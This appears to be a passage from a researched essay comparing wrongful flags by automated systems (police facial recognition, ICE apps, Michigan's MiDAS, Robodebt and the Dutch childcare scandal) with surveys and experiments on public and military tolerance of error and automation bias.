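American police have no single national system like Britain's, and most of what outsiders know about their mistakes comes from lawsuits. Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026) cites an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) count in which a Florida man named Dillon is at least the fifteenth person known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false match. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* also puts the number at over a dozen.

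Dillon lives in Fort Myers, in southwest Florida. Police in Jacksonville Beach, in the northeast, arrested him at home in front of his wife while looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application left out several facts that pointed to his innocence. The picture given to the software was poor. A search of licence-plate cameras indicated that his vehicles had not been in the county around the time of the incident. The suspect was supposedly a regular at the restaurant, which was unlikely for someone living so far away, and Dillon's distinctive features didn't match the suspect's.

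This is the plaintiff's account, which the police may dispute. If it is accurate, the investigators had done some of the checking meant to catch a false match and found evidence of a mistake, but they sought the warrant without telling the judge about it.

A false match can also come from outside the police. Burt (2026) reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* that police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched his face. A police force can set a careful threshold for its own software and still act on a match from a company that set a careless one. CaraComp also reports the case of a grandmother who spent six months in jail after a wrong match.

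The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) in an earlier case against Detroit quotes James Craig, a former head of the city's police, as saying that if officers used only the software, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify". This was an off-the-cuff estimate of the share of flags that are wrong. It is compatible with the British laboratory's figure of 99%, which covers only searches for people who are in the database. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, and even if the culprit is, at least 199 of the 200 faces returned by a search belong to other people, assuming one photograph per person.

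#### The Kentucky ruling

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case. Police in the city of Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He then sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer.

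The judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit and said that Kilmer could not, at this stage, rely on qualified immunity, a rule that protects American officials from many lawsuits. The ruling does not establish that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. It limits what police may do with a match but does not restrict which threshold they choose.

The principle was not new to the police. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's policy already treated facial recognition only as a source of leads. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) says that the process does not by itself establish probable cause, the degree of suspicion that an arrest requires. A detective who ignores an internal policy may face no consequences unless a supervisor notices. The ruling adds the risk that he will lose immunity and have to defend a lawsuit by the person he arrested.

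Osorio could sue because he could show that he had been somewhere else, knew that software had identified him, and had a lawyer. Someone who was home alone during the crime may never clear their name, and someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never learn that software made the first identification. The ACLU's count of 15 is therefore a minimum, and dividing it by the number of searches would not give a valid error rate.

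### Why nobody knows how many mistakes there are

Most false matches never lead to an arrest. An operator rejects the match, or an officer visits someone, asks where they were on a particular evening and leaves satisfied with the answer. Such a visit burdens an innocent person, but it may leave no record except a line in a notebook, and the person may not know that software was involved. Courts, journalists and campaigners mainly learn about the much smaller number of people whom the police arrest or charge.

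Wilding and Boffey write that nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a false match. British police searched the national database more than half a million times between 2018 and 2024, and Wilding and Boffey infer from this that the software could have misidentified thousands of suspects. That is plausible, but the number of searches alone can't establish it. Data are missing on how many matches officers pursued and how many of those proved wrong.

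The gap also extends to Scotland, where a review by the biometrics commissioner found that police kept almost no data on how they used facial searches, Computer Weekly reported. In August 2026, the ICO called on forces to improve how they managed the data behind facial recognition (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

Poor records also make the evidence for choosing a threshold one-sided. A force can immediately count the searches that return no match, but to count false matches it has to record each match and follow up weeks later to learn the outcome. When the chiefs' council considered the higher threshold, it knew that possible matches would drop from 56% to 14%, but it had no reports of wrongful arrests. With only that evidence, a council may choose the lower threshold even if its members care about innocent people.

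A modest sample would correct much of this. Suppose a force randomly sampled 400 of the matches its officers had acted on and found that 20 had pointed to the wrong person. Wrong matches would make up 5% of the sample, and probably between 3% and 8% of all the matches acted on. The force would need a larger sample to compare ethnic groups, and it would have to treat unsolved cases separately, since nobody knows who was guilty in those. According to Abraham, the Israeli army checked several hundred of Lavender's names before adopting the whole list. British forces that haven't recorded who became a suspect because of a search have no list to sample from.

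## Comparisons of groups with more and less political voice

An ideal test of whether political voice matters would find two groups that the same classifier wrongly flagged equally often, but only one of which could vote and had lawyers. It would then compare how long each group waited for a correction. No such case is known. The closest substitutes are American immigration enforcement, where many of the people at risk can't vote, and benefit systems in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, where many of the victims could.

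### The apps behind immigration arrests

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, arrests and deports people in the country unlawfully. It has one program that helps agents decide where to look and another that helps them identify the people they find.

The first is Palantir's ELITE. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reports that the system puts potential deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. Fortune (2026) reports that some of the data come from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

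The score concerns the address, not whether the person can lawfully be deported. A high score for a naturalised citizen would send agents to the correct address of someone they cannot lawfully deport. This could easily happen, because officers testified in a federal case in Oregon that the map shows people with an "immigration nexus", which can cover any past dealings with the immigration authorities, including those of immigrants who later became citizens. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* quotes testimony that ELITE's leads were generally "not accurate". Nobody has published an error rate for them.

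The second program, Mobile Fortify, is a phone app that matches faces. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of a privacy document, the agent photographs a person and the app sends the picture to a matching service run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). If the service finds no match, the agent can use the phone to capture fingerprints. When agents follow this order, a wrong face match could end the search before they use fingerprints, the more reliable test.

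The app's false positive rate is also unpublished. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. Suppose a photograph has a one-in-a-billion chance of wrongly matching any given stored image. If those chances are independent and the app searches every image, a person who isn't in the databases has about a 70% chance of at least one wrong match. With the British police database, which has 19 million images, the chance would be about 2%. The app may search far fewer images or use a strict threshold, but without published tests outsiders can't tell.

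The department may not know either. FedScoop found that the department's January 2026 inventory of AI systems listed Mobile Fortify as in use and "high-impact", although ICE had not finished assessing the app's effects or setting up a way to monitor harm. Federal rules required agencies to stop using any high-impact system that didn't meet minimum safeguards by 3 April. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department's July update filled in most of the missing sections. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reported in June that ICE wanted to give its facial recognition to thousands of local police officers.

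#### A match against a birth certificate

British police treat a match as a lead for an officer to check. But ICE officials have told members of Congress that a match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status, according to Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. Thompson said the officials also told them that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien (quoted in Common Dreams). Thompson's account doesn't show how often agents act this way.

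According to a coalition letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), CBP, which developed the app, doesn't treat matches as definitive and checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match. The signatories knew of no American law enforcement agency other than ICE that allowed a face match to settle who someone was. They also cited a report that ICE had wrongly judged a US citizen deportable after "biometric confirmation of his identity".

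Agents who disregard identity papers ignore evidence that could correct the software. Suppose a match leaves a 70% chance that the person is deportable. The person then produces an identity card that lawful residents are 50 times as likely to carry as deportable people are. The chance falls to about 4%, but an agent who ignores the card still acts on the 70% figure. The ratio of 50 already accounts for some cards being forged.

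In Oregon, an officer used ICE's facial recognition app to photograph a woman whom agents had detained, and got a possible match that the officer wasn't sure was her. A second search returned somebody else. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that both names were wrong. The errors show that the app couldn't reliably establish who she was, which an agent would need to know before relying on a record of her status. They don't show that she was lawfully in the country.

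### Citizens whom agents held

In *Immigration Agents Have Held More Than 170 Americans Against Their Will*, Foy (2025) used lawsuits, social media and local news to count the cases she could find from the first nine months of President Trump's second term. The government does not keep its own count.

Not all of the 170 were false positives. In about 130 cases, agents accused citizens of assaulting or obstructing officers, often at protests, although in nearly 50 of these the authorities had brought no charges or the case had been dismissed. The clearest mistakes about immigration status are the more than 50 cases in which agents held people after questioning their citizenship. Almost all of those people were Latino. The categories overlap. Like the ACLU's count of wrongful arrests after false matches, the total is a minimum and can't yield an error rate. It also doesn't show how many of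 the mistakes involved an app.

No one has reported that software was used in Leonardo Garcia Venegas's case. Agents raided the Alabama construction site where he worked, pulled out his REAL ID, which Alabama issues only to people who are legally in the country, and dismissed it as fake. They kept him in handcuffs for more than an hour. Soon afterwards, an agent found him working alone in a half-built house and rejected the card again. Agents were therefore already rejecting documents because of their own suspicions, and a "definitive" match would give them another reason to do so.

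The department told ProPublica, which published the count, that "we don't arrest US citizens for immigration enforcement" and that its agents don't racially profile. When members of Congress opened an inquiry, ProPublica reported that the department had since said no American citizens had been arrested or detained at all. More than 50 members had already written to the administration about detained citizens. Garcia Venegas sued, but federal agents are harder to sue than local police, such as the Kentucky detective who must now defend a wrongful-arrest case. The administration had also gutted the office that investigates abuse by agents.

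Being citizens therefore got these people attention but little redress. Lawful immigrants got less of both. Garcia Venegas said that agents also held two co-workers with legal status, whom a count of citizens leaves out. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for lawful residents, so the best-known statistic on wrongful immigration detention excludes the people with the least political voice.

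#### What the courts have done

The woman in Oregon, known in court as M-J-M-A-, did better than Garcia Venegas in one respect. Agents arrested her on 30 October 2025 and moved her to another state the same day. Her lawyers filed a petition at once, and ICE released her within days. The case continued after her release, and on 4 February 2026, 14 weeks after the arrest, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai barred immigration agents in Oregon from arresting anyone without a warrant unless they first had probable cause to believe that person would escape before they could get one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* records that the order protects a whole class of people and requires regular reports on such arrests. The government appealed in April.

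The judge found that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where farm workers lived. One agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. The government had told an appeals court in 2025 that it had no formal policy of making 3,000 arrests a day, a target White House adviser Stephen Miller had announced (Bloomberg Government's *White House Denies 3,000-a-Day Arrest Target as Court Limits ICE* (2025)). Both statements may be true, since a verbal order isn't a formal policy. An arrest target gives agents the same incentive that quotas gave Stalin's police and the Phoenix Program.

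The order doesn't restrict ELITE or Mobile Fortify, and suits elsewhere have gone less well. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) has a section challenging the "Biometric Scanning Policy". In what appears to be the same case, a judge ruled that the state and city had filed too late and had not shown they were entitled to sue. They have until 1 February to try again, according to Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026).

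Officials have faced only minor consequences. Carnahan of Fox News, citing the Associated Press, reports that a government lawyer apologised to one of the Oregon plaintiffs for his treatment. In a California case about arrest tactics, a judge held the government in contempt for not handing over data from agents' phones and fined it $500 a day (Law360's *Fed. Gov't Held In Contempt By Judge Over ICE Phone Data*), or about $180,000 a year, which taxpayers would cover.

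### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Benefit agencies punish people with debts instead of detention. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud by comparing claims with employers' wage records. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software could spread a quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have secretly earned $500 a week while unemployed.

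The system sent such people a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and gave them ten days to reply. If they didn't, it could find them guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the file. Claimants had to disprove the accusation, though some hadn't seen it. After a fraud finding, the state demanded the money back, with interest and a penalty of four times the disputed amount. A supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of at least $5,000, which the state could collect from wages and tax refunds.

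The 93% error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from the agency's own review. It first checked 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone, and found no fraud in 20,965 of them. The full review covered more cases and gave a somewhat lower figure:

| How the agency had decided the case | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,000 |
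| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

These are shares of wrong flags, not false positive rates. Some people wrongly found to have committed fraud still owed money because they had been overpaid through an honest mistake. The second row suggests that human review was unreliable, since staff were involved in those cases and still got almost half of them wrong, though they may have handled a different mix of cases from the software.

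Claimants' lawyers and a University of Michigan law clinic exposed the problem, and a group of claimants sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases by itself that summer, after about 22 months. It later repaid roughly $21 million and moved its director to another job. People who had lost homes or gone bankrupt also sought damages, which the state fought until Michigan's supreme court ruled in 2022 that they could sue. The state settled for $20 million that October, nine years after MiDAS began.

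The penalties went into a state fund, so false accusations initially brought in money, and F in the cost formula was negative until the lawsuits began. An agency in that position has a reason to flag innocent people even when it is not hostile to them.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department made nearly the same mistake on a larger scale. Its program, which critics called Robodebt, began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. The department took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight of the claim. Averaging is accurate only for people with a steady income all year, who seldom need to go on and off benefits.

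The department had previously used such mismatches as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, it wrote to people and told them to explain the difference, sometimes by finding payslips several years old. If they couldn't, it treated the average as fact and often added a 10% fee. Private debt collectors pursued some of them.

No one knows what share of the debts was wrong. In early 2017 the government acknowledged that about a fifth of the letters had led to no debt, but that figure counted only the flags that people had managed to refute. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but the government had to refund them too because averaged income can't prove a debt.

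#### How the scheme survived its critics

Robodebt's victims could vote, and voting is compulsory for Australian citizens. Campaigners collected their stories online, newspapers reported on the scheme from the end of 2016, and a tribunal member ruled in March 2017 that income averaging alone didn't establish a debt. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after that ruling.

The department could lose individual cases without changing the system. The tribunal's rulings weren't published and applied only to the person who had appealed. The department didn't challenge them in a higher court, where a loss would have been public and applied to other cases. When Madeleine Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, the department wiped the debt, leaving her little to sue over. That November, Deanna Amato's case produced a public declaration when the government conceded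 that her debt was unlawful. By then the government had announced that it would stop relying on averages alone. ICE's release of M-J-M-A- could have ended her case in a similar way if the Oregon court hadn't continued it.

Elections did little to stop Robodebt, and the governing coalition won again in May 2019 while it was still running. Even if all 433,000 people affected had been registered to vote, they would have made up only about 2.6% of the electorate, and many had other issues to vote on. Some other voters presumably liked the idea of a government tough on welfare cheats.

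The government announced refunds in 2020, settled a class action for a further A$112 million, and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry set up after the coalition lost power in 2022, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the responsible officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the plan would probably need a change in the law. The public service later found that a dozen current and former officials had broken its code of conduct, but several had already left and received no penalty. No minister lost office because of Robodebt while it was running.

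### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents a childcare allowance, falsely accused thousands of them of fraud. From 2013 it used a classifier to score applications for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the officials weren't told why an application had scored highly, so they had little chance of spotting a bad reason.

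Officials also chose people by group. After they suspected fewer than 200 people of Ghanaian nationality of fraud, they pulled the records of all the roughly 6,000 applicants with that nationality. A separate anti-fraud team investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to every parent who used them. The team worked on an "80/20" assumption that four fifths of the people it investigated were cheating and a fifth were not. This was a rare explicit error tolerance, but the figure was a guess. Later reviews found that most of the parents in the best-known of these investigations had done nothing wrong.

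The penalty rule then made each mistake more damaging. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill and keep proof of payment. If they couldn't show that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and could document only €900 of a €1,000 contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. Officials labelled many parents as acting with intent or gross negligence, often because the debt was large, and refused them a payment plan. Families lost jobs, homes and marriages. The government has since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims.

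#### Whose voice brought down the government?

Many victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had a migrant background, and those without Dutch nationality couldn't vote in national elections. Mark Rutte's cabinet still resigned over the scandal in January 2021, which suggests that a group's political influence doesn't depend only on its own votes.

The victims relied on other people's influence. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, began representing parents from one childcare agency in 2014 and continued after the authority withheld documents from her. The national ombudsman backed the parents in 2017 and recommended compensation. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL obtained internal papers, and two members of parliament used them to question ministers. One of them, Pieter Omtzigt, belonged to a governing party. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend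 onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), which also criticised the courts and parliament. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

Advocates with more political voice took years to get results for the parents. More than six years passed between González Pérez's first cases and the Dutch cabinet's resignation, and the ombudsman's recommendation had little effect for two years. Access to the courts didn't help as it did in Oregon, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

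The resignation also hurt the politicians less than it seemed to. An election was already scheduled for March 2021. Rutte's party came first and gained a seat, and he then led a new cabinet of the same four parties. Earlier, a junior finance minister had resigned, and the leader of the Labour Party, who had been responsible for social affairs in the previous government, gave up his candidacy. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which moved public money from one part of the state to another. Compensation has cost far more, at €30,000 or more for each recognised parent, and was still under way years later.

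### How much of the difference voice explains

Set side by side, the four cases don't line up neatly from most voice to least:

| Case | Could the victims vote? | Known share of wrong flags | From start to halt | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration apps | Citizens only | None published | ICE was seeking wider use in June 2026 | No general scheme |
| MiDAS | Mostly | 85% when software decided alone | 22 months | Refunds, then $20 million |
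| Robodebt | Mostly | Unknown | About four years | Refunds, then further settlements |
| Dutch scandal | Many, but not foreign nationals | Unknown overall | About six years | €30,000 or more per parent |

Votes alone did not guarantee a quick correction. Australians with a legal duty to vote waited about four years for the department to stop, while a Mexican woman in Oregon helped win a court order in 14 weeks. The comparison is a little unfair to Australia, because the Oregon order limits how agents make arrests but does not restrict the software. Still, it suggests that a court willing to rule for a whole class can help people more, and sooner, than voting can.

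Voice seems to have mattered more for redress. All three benefit agencies eventually repaid people, but nobody has set up a compensation scheme for citizens or lawful residents whom immigration agents held by mistake. Differences other than voice explain part of this gap. A refund reverses a wrong debt, at least on paper, while nothing similar reverses three days in a cell. The immigration cases are also more recent, and neither Robodebt nor the Dutch authority had offered victims much after the same amount of time.

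The severity of the harm doesn't explain well how quickly states corrected their errors. Wrongful deportation is at least as bad as a wrongful debt, and ProPublica reports that three young children who were citizens were deported. If severity drove correction, states should have responded fastest to the immigration cases.

Differences in documentation fit these cases better than differences in political voice do. A benefit agency that wrongly flags someone sends a letter with a name, a date and an amount. The victim knows about the flag, a lawyer can collect a hundred similar letters, and an auditor can take a sample years later. Michigan could publish an error rate because it had kept 62,784 decisions to review. If an immigration agent scans someone's face in a car park and lets them go, that person may have nothing to show a lawyer. British suspects whose faces come up in a police search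 have the same difficulty, although they can vote.

Documentation also depends partly on political voice, though. The department doesn't count the citizens it wrongly holds, despite recommendations that it should, and a government can more easily ignore such recommendations when the people affected can't punish it. The Dutch authority had plenty of records but withheld them from the parents' lawyer, and it took journalists and members of parliament to get them released.

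Public support for a policy's aim also matters. Voters who want more deportations, or fewer benefit cheats, may accept wrong flags as part of a policy they like. That would help explain why Robodebt survived an election, and why ICE can describe an app as definitive without obvious political damage. It may also help explain why China's Health Code and its Xinjiang platform had different fates, since the majority had little to fear from the flags in Xinjiang.

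Researchers know about MiDAS, Robodebt and the Dutch scandal because somebody exposed them. Systems that wrongly flag people who never find a lawyer or a reporter are missing from the table, so the available cases overstate how often states correct their errors, probably most of all for people without a political voice.

A better test is possible within immigration enforcement, where the same agents, using the same apps, wrongly stop both citizens and lawful residents. If the department recorded the legal status of everyone it released after a mistake and how many hours each person spent in custody, researchers could compare the two groups. The regular reports on warrantless arrests that the Oregon court ordered might supply a small part of those data, if the order survives the appeal.

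## Experiments and surveys on how much error people accept

In an experiment, researchers can change one detail of a story, such as the nationality of the victims, and keep the rest the same. Comparing immigration enforcement with benefit systems can't isolate the effect of political voice in this way, because the two differ in too many other respects. Participants in an experiment, however, know that nobody will really be arrested or killed.

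### Blackstone's ratio and public opinion

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1765 that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". In the cost formula, this ratio makes harming an innocent person ten times as bad as missing a guilty one (F = 10M). If acting costs nothing, the state should act only against people who are more than 91% likely to be guilty. Ezhov, Stalin's police chief, reversed the ratio, which lowers the threshold to about 9%. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should choose 50%.

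The earlier classifier, which looks for 10,000 targets in a population of a million, would flag about 19 targets and one innocent person at Blackstone's threshold. At the 50% threshold, it would flag about 520 targets and 290 innocent people.

Most Americans seem closer to a 50% threshold for conviction than to Blackstone's ratio. *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett, 2023) reports national surveys that Garrett carried out with the psychologist Gregory Mitchell. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, which summarises their work, 63% of more than 12,000 respondents said that convicting an innocent person and freeing a guilty one were equally harmful. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents gave that answer.

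Some of them may have picked the middle option to avoid a hard choice. Garrett and Mitchell tried several ways of asking, though, and most people were still unwilling to let several guilty people go to save one innocent. The answer is odd for another reason, which Garrett points out: when a court convicts the wrong person for a real crime, the guilty person also goes free. A wrongful conviction therefore usually includes the other error, and ought to be worse. (This is less true of a classifier, which can wrongly flag one person and still catch the real target.)

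These attitudes are related to how people judge a case. In one of the studies, mock jurors all saw the same evidence, but those who most wanted to avoid freeing the guilty convicted 58% of the time, compared with 25% for those who most wanted to avoid convicting the innocent. The researchers couldn't randomly assign attitudes, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. In a newer experiment about a burglary trial, the defence lawyer reminded some jurors of Blackstone's ratio, but so far the reminder hasn't weakened the link between jurors' attitudes and their verdicts.

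People's attitudes to error are also correlated with their views on police powers. In a 2015 poll described in the Cato Institute's *Blackstone's Ratio*, about seven in ten Americans who put protecting the innocent first opposed routine car searches at minor traffic stops, while those who put punishing wrongdoers first were about evenly divided.

The American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015) describes an online study with results closer to Blackstone's view. Most of the more than 500 American adults in it said that wrongful convictions were the worse error. Garrett and Mitchell's samples are much larger and come from the whole country, so they are the better guide to what Americans say. But a person who calls the two errors equal in a survey may still hesitate to punish someone who could be innocent. Experiments could test this, but in many of them participants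 have to apply the legal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, according to a paper by Stanton Hudja and colleagues discussed in ELS Blog's *Experimental Evidence of Type I and Type II Error Tradeoffs* (2025). That standard already favors avoiding wrongful convictions, so participants' choices may reveal little about their own preferences.

Some legal scholars think Blackstone's principle is wrong. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) argues that it reinforces a failure of the political process that hurts defendants. This could happen if voters who believe the courts already do a great deal to protect the accused feel less sympathy for anyone who is convicted. If so, a state that advertises its safeguards could make the public care less about the mistakes that get past them.

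### Support for police facial recognition

In a 2025 Home Office survey, 64% of respondents supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. Those figures don't show how many mistakes the supporters would accept. Someone who pictures the police catching a rapist may well say yes, but might hesitate after learning how often the software returned the wrong face for Black women in the National Physical Laboratory's tests.

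There is some evidence that information about the risk of error affects public support. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites a survey experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka on Americans' attitudes to fully autonomous weapons. The risk of hitting the wrong target reduced approval the most. Researchers could run a similar test on facial recognition by giving half of a survey's respondents the error rates and measuring how much lower their support is than the other half's.

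A survey could also ask people to imagine that the police had picked them out by mistake. Similarly, the study that the American Judges Association describes asked participants which error was worse as a matter of policy, and then which one they would rather suffer themselves.

People probably take their own risks into account. In *Preferences for Criminal Justice Error Types*, Givati (2019) tested the idea that people most dislike the error that is most likely to hurt them. In data from the United States and from 22 countries, preferences varied with gender, race and concern about crime, as that idea predicts. They also varied with education and ideology, so self-interest isn't the whole explanation. A national majority in favour of facial recognition may therefore consist largely of people who don't expect it to flag them.

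### Strikes that kill foreign civilians

The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran the best-known experiments about foreign victims. They asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which the United States could either invade, which would probably kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. One version added a peace deal that would let Ayatollah Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, remain a spiritual leader without political power. War on the Rocks reports that 41.1% chose the deal and 40.3% still preferred the nuclear strike.

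Concern for American soldiers does not easily explain the second number, because accepting the deal would have spared them as well as the Iranians. Sagan and Valentino concluded that something besides the relative value of American and Iranian lives had influenced people. One possibility is a wish to punish Iran's leaders.

But the deal also made the strike less popular, so these answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In Lawyers, Guns & Money (2019), a critic who had replicated the Iran experiment rejected the conclusion that Americans are shockingly willing to kill civilians. The critic pointed out that the scenario asks people to choose a flagrant violation of the Geneva Conventions. When bombing a city is presented as a normal policy option, respondents may assume that someone has checked whether it is legal.

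OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force* describes three experiments from August 2014 in which researchers gave a large, representative sample of Americans different mock news stories about a military crisis in Afghanistan. The researchers concluded that the public cared more about American interests and soldiers' lives than about human rights. Roblin, a scholar whose work Inkstick describes, is more hopeful and argues that concern for foreign victims comes from the same moral instincts people apply to any bystander. Roblin notes that support for the Iraq war fell sharply in 2004 after CBS broadcast photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

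Both sides may be right, because a mock news story usually gives a number of deaths, while the Abu Ghraib photographs showed particular people. The public is more likely to sympathize with a wrongly flagged person if it sees their picture and name, which an army can often prevent.

Public tolerance also changes over time. In *Moral Character or Character of War?*, Valentino (2016) finds that American support for targeting foreign civilians appears to have fallen markedly since the Vietnam War. He thinks changing morals explain only part of the decline.

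None of these scenarios involves a false positive in the strict sense. Respondents know that the victims are civilians, whereas an officer acting on a mistaken flag thinks the target is a militant. The experiments therefore measure how much people mind innocent deaths, which is one part of F, but not how certain they want the army to be before it shoots.

### What officers want from a targeting system

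Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, asked officers more directly about accuracy. In October 2023, senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges read about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI system. Each officer rated nine versions of the story. The versions randomly varied nine features, including how precise the system was, how many civilians died and who regulated it. Lushenko converted the officers' trust ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

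| Feature of the system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control shared with a human | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |

Civilian deaths affected trust the most. Trust fell by 0.31 when deaths went from the lowest level to the highest, and rose by 0.11 when precision went from moderate to maximum. One officer wanted any strike system to be more than 95% accurate if no human could be held accountable for it. The 90% accuracy that Israeli officers reported for Lavender would not meet that standard. Even at 95% accuracy, a list of 37,000 names would include 1,850 mistakes.

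Another officer would accept civilian casualties "if it saves at least as many US soldiers". This allows at most one civilian casualty per US soldier saved, a much stricter limit than those reported from Gaza. But it is one comment from an officer who wasn't fighting a war at the time.

Lushenko (2024) says in *Trust but verify* that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers and that they aren't a representative sample of the American military. The word "precision" is also ambiguous. Lushenko takes it to imply that few targets are misidentified, but some officers may have taken it to mean that a missile lands where they aimed it, which is the confusion Suchman complains about.

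In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets training to be officers at American universities. They were more willing than the senior officers to work with less accurate systems, especially systems that contributed most to the mission. The cadets may grow more cautious with experience, or they may still be as tolerant of error when they become commanders.

#### Trust and approval

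Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve the use of AI weapons they don't trust. On a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko said that senior officers learn to support the technology whatever their doubts, because the top brass describe it as game-changing. Officers could therefore say in a survey of trust that they want 95% accuracy, yet approve systems with much less.

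Officers trusted regulated systems more, perhaps because they expected regulation to prevent mistakes. But Lushenko also suggests that international rules could help spread the blame for civilian deaths, and that approval from Congress could help shield commanders when things go wrong. If this explains their trust, oversight could make officers more comfortable with errors without making errors less common.

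### How people respond to a machine's advice

Armies and police forces rely on human reviewers to catch a classifier's mistakes. Reviewers can fail through automation bias, trusting a machine more than its accuracy justifies, or through algorithm aversion, ignoring it when it is right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes how overreliance on a Patriot missile system's automated settings contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988. The ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew didn't believe it and shot the plane down.

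Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as well tested or still in training.

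People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a bit more, and 16% for those with the most. Giving reviewers a short introduction to AI could therefore make them defer to an algorithm more often.

#### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could work out the right answer for themselves. When the AI gave incorrect advice in these rounds, the cadets switched to follow it an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the other group, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice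 scores.

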